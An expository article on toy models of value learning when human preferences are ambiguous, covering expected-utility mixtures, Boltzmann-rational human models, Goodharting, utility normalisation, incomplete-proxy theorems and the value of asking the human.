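# Toy models of value learning when human preferences are ambiguous

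## What does a toy model of value learning contain?

Value learning is the problem, in artificial intelligence research, of how a machine can find out what a person wants when nobody has written those wants down in full. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the usual argument against programming values in directly. Coding values into an agent is very hard and mistakes could do severe harm, so several researchers have proposed that the agent learn its values during development, somewhat as children learn theirs.

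A toy model of value learning reduces the problem to a decision small enough to solve by hand. An AI acts on behalf of one person. It has a short list of candidate utility functions, each a possible numerical ranking of outcomes by how much she values them, and it assigns each candidate a probability. It must then act, ask her a question, or leave the choice to her. Researchers build such models mainly to study ambiguous preferences, where the available information fits more than one candidate.

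### A holiday for Ana

Suppose an AI assistant has to book a holiday for Ana. It can take three actions: book a trip to the mountains, book a trip to the sea, or buy a flexible ticket that works for either destination but gives her a plainer holiday. Each action leads to one outcome with certainty. The assistant is uncertain only about Ana's taste. It considers two possibilities, that she is a mountain lover or that she is a sea lover, with the scores below.

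| Booking | Worth to a mountain lover | Worth to a sea lover | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain trip | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Sea trip | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| Flexible ticket | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The assistant's prior, p, is the probability it gives to "mountain lover" before it sees any evidence. It gives "sea lover" the remaining 1 − p. The assistant takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the action's two scores, weighted by these probabilities. Averaging the two utility functions this way for every action produces a new utility function, the mixture, shown in the last column of the table.

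The flexible ticket beats the mountain trip when 6 > 10p, so when p is below 0.6. It beats the sea trip when 6 > 10(1 − p), so when p is above 0.4. The assistant therefore buys the flexible ticket when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, books the mountains when p is above 0.6, and books the sea when p is below 0.4. At exactly 0.4 or 0.6, two bookings tie. Outside the middle range, the assistant risks booking the wrong trip. At p = 0.7, for example, it books the mountain trip, which has an expected utility of 7, even though there is a 30% chance that the holiday is worth nothing to Ana and the flexible ticket would guarantee her 6.

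The calculation so far uses no evidence about Ana, and changing only the prior can change the decision. Suppose two assistants have the same actions, the same candidates and no information about her, but one has a prior of 0.55 and the other has a prior of 0.65. The first buys the flexible ticket, and the second flies her to the mountains.

How often this matters depends on how good the compromise is. If the flexible ticket is worth f to either kind of Ana, the assistant buys it for every p between 1 − f/10 and f/10. At f = 8, that range is 0.2 to 0.8. If f is below 5, the assistant always gambles, whatever its prior.

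The table also implicitly assumes that a 10 for the mountain lover counts for as much as a 10 for the sea lover. Adding scores from different utility functions requires a normalisation, a rule that puts them on one scale, and the example stipulates one.

### Learning from what Ana does

Now the assistant learns that Ana won a free weekend last spring and chose the mountains over the sea. It uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities. For each candidate, it multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that candidate is right. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

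The toy model also needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with given preferences behaves, answers or errs. The utility functions alone don't determine the likelihood, because they describe what Ana likes but not how reliably she picks it.

The standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a person picks better options more often, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note how widespread it is in psychology, economics and AI. In its simplest form, the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is

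P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / (sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over all the options c′)

A reward function is a utility function that scores states and actions step by step. For a single choice like Ana's, the two are equivalent. The constant β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows without limit, she always picks a best option, so her choice rules out every reward function that scores another available option higher. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. If we assume only that a person gets, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the Boltzmann formula is the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the one that adds the least to that assumption. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

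If β is 0.1 and the weekend has the same scores as the holiday, a mountain lover picks the mountains with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and a sea lover picks them with probability 0.27. Seeing Ana pick the mountains therefore multiplies the odds that she is a mountain lover by the ratio of these probabilities, about 2.7. Three assistants with different priors end up as follows.

| Prior p | Booking before the evidence | p after the evidence | Booking after the evidence |
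|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Sea trip | 0.23 | Sea trip |
| 0.3 | Sea trip | 0.54 | Flexible ticket |
| 0.5 | Flexible ticket | 0.73 | Mountain trip |

All three assistants saw the same weekend and applied the same human model, but they make three different bookings. In this case, more evidence would lead them to agree. If Ana's choices are independent of one another, each further mountain weekend multiplies the odds by 2.7. After three mountain weekends in total, even the assistant that started at a probability of 0.1 reaches 0.69 and books the mountains.

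Evidence in these models can take forms other than a choice between two holidays. Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of behaviour fit the same formula if the designer supplies the set of options the person was implicitly choosing from and a rule that translates each option into something the reward function can score. If Ana cancels a booking while the assistant is halfway through it, her options were to cancel or to let it run, and the cancellation is evidence that she ranks the finished booking below the abandoned one. As Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, nobody observes the implicit set of options, and a designer who guesses it wrongly may infer the wrong reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent receives a reward signal, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but treats it as evidence about the true utility function instead of trying to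 maximise the signal itself.

### The general formula

The holiday example is a special case of a formula that Stuart Armstrong wrote out in 2012 in a post with the title *Cake, or death!*. The agent chooses the action a that makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ_w p(w | e, a) · ( Σ_u u(w) · p(C(u) | w) )

The outer sum runs over possible worlds w, which are full descriptions of how things turn out. The term p(w | e, a) is the probability of world w, given the evidence e so far and the action a. The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions u. Each contributes its score for the world, u(w), weighted by p(C(u) | w), where C(u) is the statement that u is the correct utility function. For each possible action, the agent multiplies each world's inner sum by that world's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest total.

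For Ana, the outer sum has one term because each booking leads to one world. After the weekend, p is 0.73, so the inner sum is 10 × 0.73 + 0 × 0.27 = 7.3 for the mountain trip and 6 for the flexible ticket.

All the learning happens through p(C(u) | w). A companion post on value loading, an earlier name for much the same idea, credits its content to Daniel Dewey and gives the simplest possible case, an AI that trusts its programmers completely. The utility function that ranks cake above death has probability 1 in a world where the programmers have said that cake is better, and probability 0 in a world where they have said the opposite. Dewey also lists what the formula leaves open: how to represent all the worlds and utility functions, whether "correct" should mean true or believed by humans, how to define the probability of correctness, and how to add up utility functions at all. A toy model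 settles all of these by stipulation, which makes the model clear but also causes much of the later trouble.

An earlier version of the formula appears in Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* (2011), which partly inspired the value-loading post. Dewey's version uses streams of observations and actions where the post uses worlds. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) keeps the same structure but replaces worlds with complete histories and the single action with a policy, which is a rule for acting in every situation.

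A commenter on the value-loading post pointed out that the formula's inner sum depends only on w, so it is itself a single utility function. An agent that is uncertain about values in this way therefore behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of the mixture. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir proved a version of this for decisions over many steps. For a fixed policy, total reward is a linear function of the rewards in the individual states, so the policy's average value over all candidate reward functions equals its value under the average candidate. An agent with a probability distribution over reward functions can therefore act well by following the best policy for the mean reward. The proof assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts.

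The paper by Ramachandran and Amir belongs to a second line of work behind these models, inverse reinforcement learning, which is the problem of working out from an agent's behaviour which reward function it is optimising. Stuart Russell defined the problem in 1998, taking as given measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000, extracts a reward function from optimal behaviour. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir put a prior over reward functions, treated the expert's actions as evidence, and used a Boltzmann-type exponential likelihood so that the expert could make mistakes. Their model is the holiday model extended over time, with the expert in Ana's place.

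Much of inverse reinforcement learning aims to imitate people, which at best matches human performance. Rohin Shah's post *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes this from the more ambitious aim of learning a utility function that captures what people care about. A system more capable than people could then maximise that function and do better for them than they would have done themselves. Toy models with an explicit utility function and an agent that maximises it are designed with this ambitious aim in mind.

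### Why the models are so small

In realistic problems the Bayesian update is often intractable. Ramachandran and Amir could not compute the mean reward directly even for the simplest prior. Instead, they sampled reward functions using a random walk, which has to recompute the best policy whenever a step changes it. If a system of that size makes a strange decision, the cause may be the sampling, the optimiser, the human model or the prior, and finding out which is laborious.

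With two candidates and three bookings, a reader can check every step by hand. If the assistant gambles with Ana's holiday, the cause must be one of the model's few numbers, and changing them one at a time shows which. Shah defends a similar idealisation for what he calls the specification problem, the problem of defining the behaviour one would want from an AI. He allows hopelessly impractical schemes there, including ones that assume unlimited computing power and unlimited data about people. If a definition fails even when every calculation is exact, a faster computer will not fix it. Good behaviour in a toy model supports a much weaker conclusion, because the designer picked the candidates and made sure the correct one was among them.

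### Four meanings of ambiguity

Writers on value learning use "ambiguous" for at least four different situations, and a method that helps with one can be useless for another.

Several utility functions may fit the same evidence. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with an agent that keeps choosing an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any one of the three would explain the choice. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* identifies this degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. Ana's weekend in the mountains fits a love of mountains, a love of quiet or a dislike of sand, and more weekends of the same kind may never distinguish between these explanations.

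Several human models may also fit the evidence. If the prior stays at 0.5 but β falls from 0.1 to 0.03, so that Ana chooses more carelessly, the same weekend raises p only to 0.57, and the assistant buys the flexible ticket instead of booking the mountains. The models can also differ in more than the value of β. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. It compares two assumptions about her. The first is that her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. Under this assumption, an observer can learn which option is best for her, and no algorithm can guarantee more. The second is that she chooses Boltzmann-rationally on estimates of her own tastes that become accurate over time. The observer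 can then recover the scores themselves, up to a constant that has to be set in advance, because how often she makes an inferior choice indicates how inferior it is. This difference matters to the assistant, because if it knew only that Ana is happiest in the mountains, it could not tell whether she would value a flexible ticket at 6 or at 2.

It is debatable whether the Boltzmann model should be the default. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Laidlaw and Dragan propose an alternative that allows for systematic errors and that predicted human behaviour better in their experiments. They argue that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain human behaviour even when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. Their experiments covered prediction and human-AI collaboration. They expect the better predictions to improve reward learning too,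 but left testing this to future work.

In a third situation, nothing justifies any single prior. Ramachandran and Amir recommend a uniform prior for a designer who is completely agnostic, one concentrated near zero if most states probably carry negligible reward, and one with peaks at both ends for tasks with a few clear goals. This advice helps a designer who knows what sort of task it is, but not an assistant with no grounds for preferring p = 0.35 to p = 0.45, even though it would send Ana to the sea at the lower value and buy her the flexible ticket at the higher one. Decision theorists have used "ambiguity" in this sense since Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work, and one of their responses is to keep a set of priors.

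Finally, Ana's preferences may be unsettled. In the discussion under Shah's post, several commenters worry that even a person's considered goals could depend on which of two moral arguments she happens to hear. Ana's holiday preferences may be similar, if she would come to love whichever place she visited first. There would then be no fact yet about which place she prefers, so a prior of 0.5 would no longer express the assistant's ignorance of one.

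## What does the AI do when it cannot learn which utility function is right?

Suppose Ana's assistant has to book tonight and cannot reach her. It will get no more evidence about her taste, so it must decide using only its prior and the table of scores. It can still choose by maximising the mixture, but the choice can look reckless because a tiny difference in probability may settle it.

### A slim lead settles everything

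*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) reduces the problem to a robot on a short row of squares. Each turn, the robot can move one square left or right, or stay put. There are two candidate reward functions. U_L gives 1 point for every turn on the left square, and U_R gives 1 point for every turn on the right square. The centre square scores nothing under either. The robot assigns a probability of 0.501 to U_L and 0.499 to U_R, and it has no way to find out more.

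Each turn spent on the left has an expected reward of 0.501, compared with 0.499 on the right, so the robot goes left and stays there forever. If U_R is the true reward function, the robot never earns a point, even though it assigned U_R almost the same probability as U_L.

This looks like an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Armstrong calls the robot's behaviour "Goodharting" but argues that the robot is right to do it.

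Suppose a person whose true reward is U_R chooses the robot's policy before she knows which function it will favour. She knows that the robot will be unsure between U_R and a rival function that gives reward only where U_R gives none, and that it is equally likely to favour either. If the robot maximises the function it favours, she has an even chance of getting one point every turn or nothing, for an average of 0.5 per turn. If it moves back and forth between the two ends, it spends one turn in four on the right square, so she averages 0.25. She should prefer the first policy, and a person whose true reward is U_L should too, for the same reason. Both would accept it in advance, and the loser would object only after learning that she had lost.

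Comparing the gamble only with shuttling makes it look somewhat better than it is. The robot could instead spend the first half of a long run on one square and the second half on the other, crossing once. That guarantees either person nearly 0.5 a turn. With linear rewards, the gamble therefore beats an even split only by the turn lost in crossing. A small change in the assumptions, such as making the agent care about its worst case, can lead it to choose the split.

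### When the gamble is fair

The robot maximises the average of its two reward functions. In this example, that is the same as maximising only the more likely one, but the two policies differ once a compromise exists. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 under U_L and 0.5 under U_R, and another with these values reversed. At the same probabilities, the compromise that leans towards U_L has an expected reward of 0.60 a turn, against 0.501 for the left square. A robot that averages goes to that compromise and stays there, while one that follows only the more likely function stays on the left and gets about 0.1 less every turn. Ana's assistant would make the same mistake at p = 0.55 if it ignored the sea lover and booked the mountains, worth 5.5 on average, instead of a flexible ticket worth 6.

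The argument also needs the true function to have a fair chance of being the favourite. Armstrong considers this condition the hardest to guarantee and expects that it often won't hold. Human preferences are complicated and the usual stand-ins for them are too simple, so a learning method that penalises complexity will rate the stand-ins as more probable. Suppose the true function is the favourite only one time in five. The gamble then gives the person 0.2 a turn on average, while an even split gives her nearly 0.5. She would want the robot to split its time or, better, to have a different prior. In the extreme case, nobody put the true function on the list, so it has zero probability.

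The candidates must also share a scale. The left and right squares are equally easy to reach and give the same reward, but other candidates can differ on both counts. A reward function with a 1% probability that gives 100 times the ordinary reward counts as much in the average as a certain one that gives the ordinary amount. An AI with a long list of candidates will therefore put its effort into the few that are easy to score highly on and not too improbable. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. For example, flourishing lives are hard to produce, while a high score on a crude index of flourishing may be easy to get, so the average can favour the index even if the AI gives actual flourishing a higher probability of being the right goal.

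### Diminishing returns

Armstrong's remaining condition concerns the shape of the rewards. In the two-square world they are linear, so the millionth turn on the left is worth as much as the first. Few human goods work this way. For example, he notes that hardly anyone would rate a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun as equal to one with both. He thinks people fear Goodharting partly because they know this tacitly but write down models with linear rewards.

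The effect is easy to compute. An AI has 100 hours to divide between two goals, and its probabilities that each is the one the person cares about are 0.55 and 0.45. If a goal's value is proportional to the hours spent on it, each hour is worth 0.55 on the likelier goal and 0.45 on the other, and the likelier goal gets all 100. Now let the value of h hours be the square root of h. The AI maximises

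0.55 · √h + 0.45 · √(100 − h)

At the best division, moving a little time from one goal to the other gains nothing. This happens when h/(100 − h) = (0.55/0.45)², or about 1.49, so the more likely goal gets about 60 hours. If that goal has probability p, it gets 100 · p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) hours. The table gives its hours under this and three other assumptions about returns.

| Probability of the likelier goal | Value h (linear) | Value h^0.9 | Value √h | Value log h |
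|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 100 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 88 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 |

Lowering the probability from 0.501 to 0.499 moves all 100 hours from one goal to the other if returns are linear, but less than half an hour if they follow a square root.

Armstrong makes the same change to the robot. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). He also discounts later turns slightly, because otherwise the robot could always do better by putting off its next move and would have no best policy. The robot then keeps returning to both squares forever, whatever nonzero probabilities it started with.

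A commenter on the post doubted that anyone could infer the right rate of diminishing returns. The table supports this concern, since at a probability of 0.55 the more likely goal gets 60 hours with one plausible curve and 88 with another. The same commenter noticed that if an AI averages over several possible curves, those that flatten most slowly dominate the average because they reach the highest values. A hundred hours are worth 100 on the linear curve and only 10 on the square-root curve. Armstrong proposed normalising the curves first, which makes the result depend on the choice of scale.

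### The Pareto boundary

Plotting the available policies shows why some problems produce extreme choices and others don't. Each policy is a point, with its score under one candidate utility function on the horizontal axis and its score under the other on the vertical axis. The Pareto boundary consists of the policies for which no alternative scores higher under one candidate without scoring lower under the other. Points with the same expected utility lie on a straight line with slope −p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the horizontal candidate. The AI maximises expected utility by choosing the last available point this line touches as it slides up and to the right.

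In the 100-hour problem with linear returns, the boundary is a diagonal line, so the last point of contact is one of the two ends unless p is exactly 0.5. With square-root returns, the two scores are √h and √(100 − h). Their squares add up to 100, so the boundary is a quarter circle, and the point of contact moves smoothly along it as p changes.

The holiday example has only three points: (10, 0) for the mountain trip, (0, 10) for the sea trip and (6, 6) for the flexible ticket. The flexible ticket lies above the line joining the other two. The edges on either side of it have a steepness of 1.5 and 2/3, which correspond to p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, the limits found in the first section. A ticket worth less than 5 would lie below the line, so the assistant never buys one.

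A small error in the prior does little damage when the boundary is rounded, but it can send the AI to the wrong end when the boundary is flat. Armstrong expects flat boundaries more often when the candidate utility functions are antagonistic than when they merely compete for resources. An example of an antagonistic pair is "keep people happy" and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters.

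Armstrong's example of antagonism is a square worth 1.5 under U_L and −0.1 under U_R, together with its mirror image. The robot chooses the square that favours U_L, for an expected 0.70 a turn, even though this makes things worse by the standard of U_R. Armstrong first called such cases negative-sum. A commenter pointed out that the two scores on this square add up to 1.4, more than the 1.2 on the compromise square, and suggested that the problem is how far the losing candidate falls below the default. Armstrong agreed that his wording had been wrong.

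### Errors that cancel out

Designers often have one formula that they know is imperfect, and only a vague idea of how it is wrong, rather than the short list of candidates considered so far. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong writes the true utility function as U = V + W, where V is the proxy, a known stand-in that the AI can compute, and W is the unknown error. He assumes that the errors are symmetric, so that each possible W is exactly as probable as −W. When the AI averages over all of them, the errors cancel and only V remains, so the AI behaves exactly as it would if it believed the proxy were perfect.

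Suppose a proxy for Ana's taste scores the mountain trip 7 and the flexible ticket 6. The assistant trusts the 6 but thinks the 7 is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. The trip is then worth either 3 or 11, and the assistant books it because the average, 7, is higher than 6. It would still book the trip if the possible error were 40, because the average would still be 7.

People who invoke Goodhart's law usually also know that maximising the proxy tends to make things worse. In Armstrong's example, a factory maximises the number of straight pieces of metal as a proxy for nails. A powerful enough factory would make ever more of these pieces and ever fewer nails. Armstrong turns this knowledge into a constraint. Let C be the amount by which the proxy-maximising policy beats some default policy under V. If the default is nevertheless better under the true utility function, the error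 W must favour the default by more than C. This rules out more than half of the possible errors, and the rest no longer cancel out.

For Ana, let the default be the flexible ticket. The mountain trip scores 1 higher on the proxy, so it can be the worse booking only if its error is below −1. The only possible error that low is −4. With that error, the mountain trip is worth 3, so the assistant buys the flexible ticket.

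A commenter showed that the constraint is weaker than it looks. If the sea trip has a proxy score of 6.9, with its own independent error of plus or minus 4, knowing that the mountain trip is a mistake gives the assistant no information about the sea trip. The assistant therefore books the sea trip, the next most extreme option on the list. To prevent this, the designer would have to add that every policy with a very high proxy score is suspect. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information cannot help much.

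It is not obvious why a proxy should overstate true utility rather than understate it. For any true utility function U and proxy V, the function 2U − V is a proxy with the opposite error, so wherever V overstates U, 2U − V understates it by the same amount. *The reverse Goodhart problem* examines this symmetry. One commenter objected that nobody could use 2U − V as a proxy without already knowing U, and the reply was that V could just as well be defined from 2U − V. Since the mathematics gives no reason to single out either proxy, the expectation that over-optimised proxies end badly has to come from what people know about human values and about how they choose their measures.

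The cancellation also requires the errors to be symmetric after the AI has seen the proxy's scores. If a score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, an exceptionally high score is a reason to suspect a large positive error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* examines how the harm depends on the distributions of value and error. If both follow the same bell curve, selecting for a high score raises them about equally. If both have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve, an extreme score will consist almost entirely of value or almost entirely of error. If the extremes of error are also larger than those of value, selecting ever harder for a high score eventually produces no expected gain in value.

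### Scale and prior cannot be separated

If we multiply every score in the sea lover's column of the holiday table by 3, the sea trip is worth 30 to her, the flexible ticket 18 and the mountain trip 0. A sea lover with these scores would make the same choices as before, including choices between gambles, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. But the rescaling changes the mixture. At p = 0.5, the mountain trip now has an expected utility of 5, the flexible ticket 12 and the sea trip 15, so the assistant books the sea trip instead of the flexible ticket it bought before at this prior.

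A change of prior would have had the same effect. If the scores stay as they were and p falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the odds in favour of the sea lover rise from 1 to 3, and the assistant also books the sea. In general, a candidate with probability p_i and scale s_i has the same influence as a candidate on the ordinary scale with probability

p_i · s_i / (sum of p_j · s_j over all the candidates)

A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* wrote this out for two reward functions. An assistant with an even prior and tripled scores makes the same bookings as one with a prior of 0.25 and the original scores. Further evidence about Ana would not separate them, because Bayes' rule multiplies both assistants' odds by the same factor as long as they use the same likelihoods. Defending a prior of 0.5 as neutral therefore doesn't justify the assistant's decision unless the designer also defends a scale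 for the scores.

Economists know this difficulty as the problem of comparing utility between people, and moral philosophers meet it when they are unsure which ethical theory is true. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by Armstrong, shows how one theory can dominate without normalisation. In its example, a person gives a little credence to "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average wellbeing by 2 to the power of the population. If one option creates ten thousand people, the multiplier has more than 3,000 digits, so the theory determines the choice however absurd the person finds it.

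*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord) compares rules that rescale each function by a statistical property of its scores. Range normalisation gives every candidate the same distance between its best and worst scores. Variance normalisation gives every candidate the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Both rules undo the tripling of the sea lover's scores, restoring the original table, but they behave differently when the list of bookings changes.

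| List of bookings | Prior p | Booking with range normalisation | Booking with variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 0.5 | Flexible ticket | Flexible ticket |
| An Arctic trip added | 0.5 | Sea trip | Flexible ticket |
| The original three | 0.59 | Flexible ticket | Flexible ticket |
| The mountain trip listed eight times | 0.59 | Flexible ticket | Mountain trip |

The Arctic trip is worth −6 to a mountain lover and 0 to a sea lover, so nobody would ever book it. But it stretches the mountain lover's range from 10 to 16, so range normalisation shrinks all her scores and the AI switches to the trip the sea lover prefers. Variance normalisation is less sensitive to a single bad option, but it would make the same switch if the Arctic trip were worth −10 to a mountain lover.

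Listing a trip more than once doesn't affect range normalisation, because the best and worst scores stay the same, but it does affect variance normalisation. Eight listings of the same mountain trip reduce the mountain lover's variance slightly more than the sea lover's, which is enough to change the choice of an assistant that was already close to the limit of 0.6. Armstrong's post raises the broader objection that the variance can change when the world contains distinctions that none of the candidates care about, such as the colour of ink used in a proposal. A designer therefore cannot simply leave irrelevant details out of the model.

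Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still tentatively favour variance. They formalise in two ways the idea that every theory should have an equal say, and variance is the only rule they can derive from reasonable axioms under both. Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, found that range normalisation has the best formal properties of the rules he compared, but he doubts its meaning because it is unclear why the worst conceivable outcome should affect how much a candidate counts. A commenter on his post added that variance is more practical, because an AI can estimate it from a sample of policies, while finding the best and worst policies is often intractable.

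Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also argue against normalising over the options of a single decision, as in the table above. They prove that any such rule can lead the agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate decisions. They propose normalising instead over all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by how likely each was to arise. That would reduce the influence of a single Arctic trip, but the designer would then need a prior over decisions as well as tastes.

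Both rules discard how strongly Ana prefers one holiday to the other. If she were a sea lover who would enjoy the mountains almost as much, her scores would have a small spread, and either rule would stretch it until her mild preference counted as much as a mountain lover's strong one. Equal influence is an attractive principle for rival moral theories, but here the assistant is comparing two guesses about one person, and the strength of her preference is part of what it is trying to learn.

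### When the true function is missing

All of this assumes that the right utility function is among the candidates. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when it isn't, because the AI's objective leaves out some things the person cares about.

In the model, a state s of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that matters to the human. The human's utility function U is continuous and rises with every attribute. Because resources are limited, a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. It changes the world step by step, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible.

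The robot in this model is certain of its proxy, but the analysis also applies to a robot that averages over candidate utility functions. If every candidate omits the same attribute, their weighted average omits it too, whatever the prior, and so is also an incomplete proxy.

Their basic theorem is that if the process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the state was not final.

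Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Her utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that each attribute starts at 4 and none can fall below 0, so her utility starts at 16. The system can first use spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each without lowering the other two, which increases her utility to 19.7. After that, it can improve the proxy only by lowering diversity and wellbeing. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0. Her utility is then 14.1, lower than if she had never switched the system on.

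An omitted attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when the damage is unlimited. They prove that, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough, the damage is unlimited for every incomplete proxy exactly when a condition called compactness holds. Roughly, compactness means that, for any chosen level of utility, moving the state of the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible with the available resources or worse than that level. One set of assumptions that guarantees compactness includes diminishing returns, meaning that an extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less and less utility as the attribute grows. Diminishing returns protected the less likely goal in the 100-hour problem, where the AI knew about both goals. Here they make the omission more harmful, because the robot keeps giving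 up omitted attributes that have become very valuable to gain more of attributes that have become nearly worthless.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's forthcoming philosophical re-examination of the model, accepts the basic theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In its main example, a person cares about the sum of two features, x and y, each at least 0, and feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy is x alone. Maximising it leads to a state with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the world starts at (3, 3), her utility drops from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), her utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, because y can fall by only 2 before reaching its lower bound, while x gains about 2.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why only the first is harmful.

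Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth applies an S-shaped function, with values between 0 and 1, to the sum x + y. The new utility function ranks all states as before but no longer satisfies compactness, and the proxy does just as badly when judged by it.

He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in the best feasible states, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. If it holds, maximising the proxy never reaches the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. In Neth's example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), which matches the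 results.

An example from the comments on *All I know is Goodhart* shows the difference. The true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x + y can be at most 20. If x starts at 2 and y at 10, true utility rises from 22 to 30 while resources are plentiful, then falls to 20 as the optimiser converts all of y into x. Compactness fails because one could in principle keep trading x for the more valuable y without limit. Actual Balance holds because no state with y at 0 is worth more than 20.

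Another advantage of Actual Balance is that it needs only a ranking of states from better to worse. Nobody has to choose a unit of utility, so the problem of normalisation does not arise. But the condition does not show how large the loss is. To measure that, Neth goes back to numerical utilities. In his example, the best feasible state is worth about 6.64 to the person, which is 2.4 more than they get when the AI uses the proxy. It would therefore be worth giving up as much as 2.4 in utility to find and use the true function instead.

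Neth acknowledges that the model has limits. It describes where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there, so a proxy may be useful for a long time before it fails. It doesn't include strategic behaviour, and it includes uncertainty only in a sketch in the appendix, where each feature stands for an expected value. In the model, every change in the world is also due to the optimiser.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute unchanged. A suitable proxy then agrees with the true utility function on every state the robot can reach, so any gain on the proxy is a real gain. They concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The second remedy is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. If nothing limits the robot's behavior between replacements, it might wreck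 an omitted attribute for a tiny improvement in the proxy, so the best she can guarantee herself is no gain, by switching it off at once. If the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly, she can do better by always giving it the attributes she currently cares about most relative to the resources they use. Combining the two remedies, with a proxy that pairs the attributes she cares about most and least, leads to the best feasible state.

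Neth objects that this assumes away the original difficulty. To update the proxy correctly, the person must be able to measure every attribute and know how her true utility responds to it, and if she could do that, she would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest strategy of optimising the best proxy available and stopping when things get worse. She then needs to know only whether her utility is going up or down, though even this can be difficult if the harm is delayed or has several causes. The AI must also let itself be switched off. Requiring good results on several proxies at once helps only if at least one of them includes the missing attribute.

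## When does the AI gain by asking or deferring?

Suppose the assistant reaches Ana after all and asks which trip she wants. If her answer is always right, it books the right trip and the holiday is worth 10 to her, whatever the prior was. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before acting. Here it is

10 − max(10p, 10(1 − p), 6)

where the subtracted term is the expected utility of the best booking without her answer. At p = 0.5, that booking is the flexible ticket, worth 6, so asking gains 4. The gain is the same for every prior between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside this range it shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. At p = 0.9 the mountain trip is already worth 9 on average, so asking gains only 1.

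An assistant that was certain of the mixture would never ask Ana anything, because it would have nothing to learn from her. At p = 0.5, it would score each trip 5 and the ticket 6, and treat those scores as final. An uncertain assistant behaves the same way only while it can't learn more.

### Costs and wrong answers

If a question would bother Ana because she is asleep or tired of messages, the assistant subtracts a penalty from the gain of asking. With a penalty of 2 and a reliable answer, it asks only when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

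Wrong answers also reduce the gain. Suppose Ana names the wrong trip with probability e, perhaps because she misreads the message. The assistant updates on her answer with Bayes' rule and then makes the best booking. The table shows the gain from asking, before any cost.

| Prior p | Gain if Ana is never wrong | Gain if she is wrong 10% of the time | Gain if she is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
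| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 |

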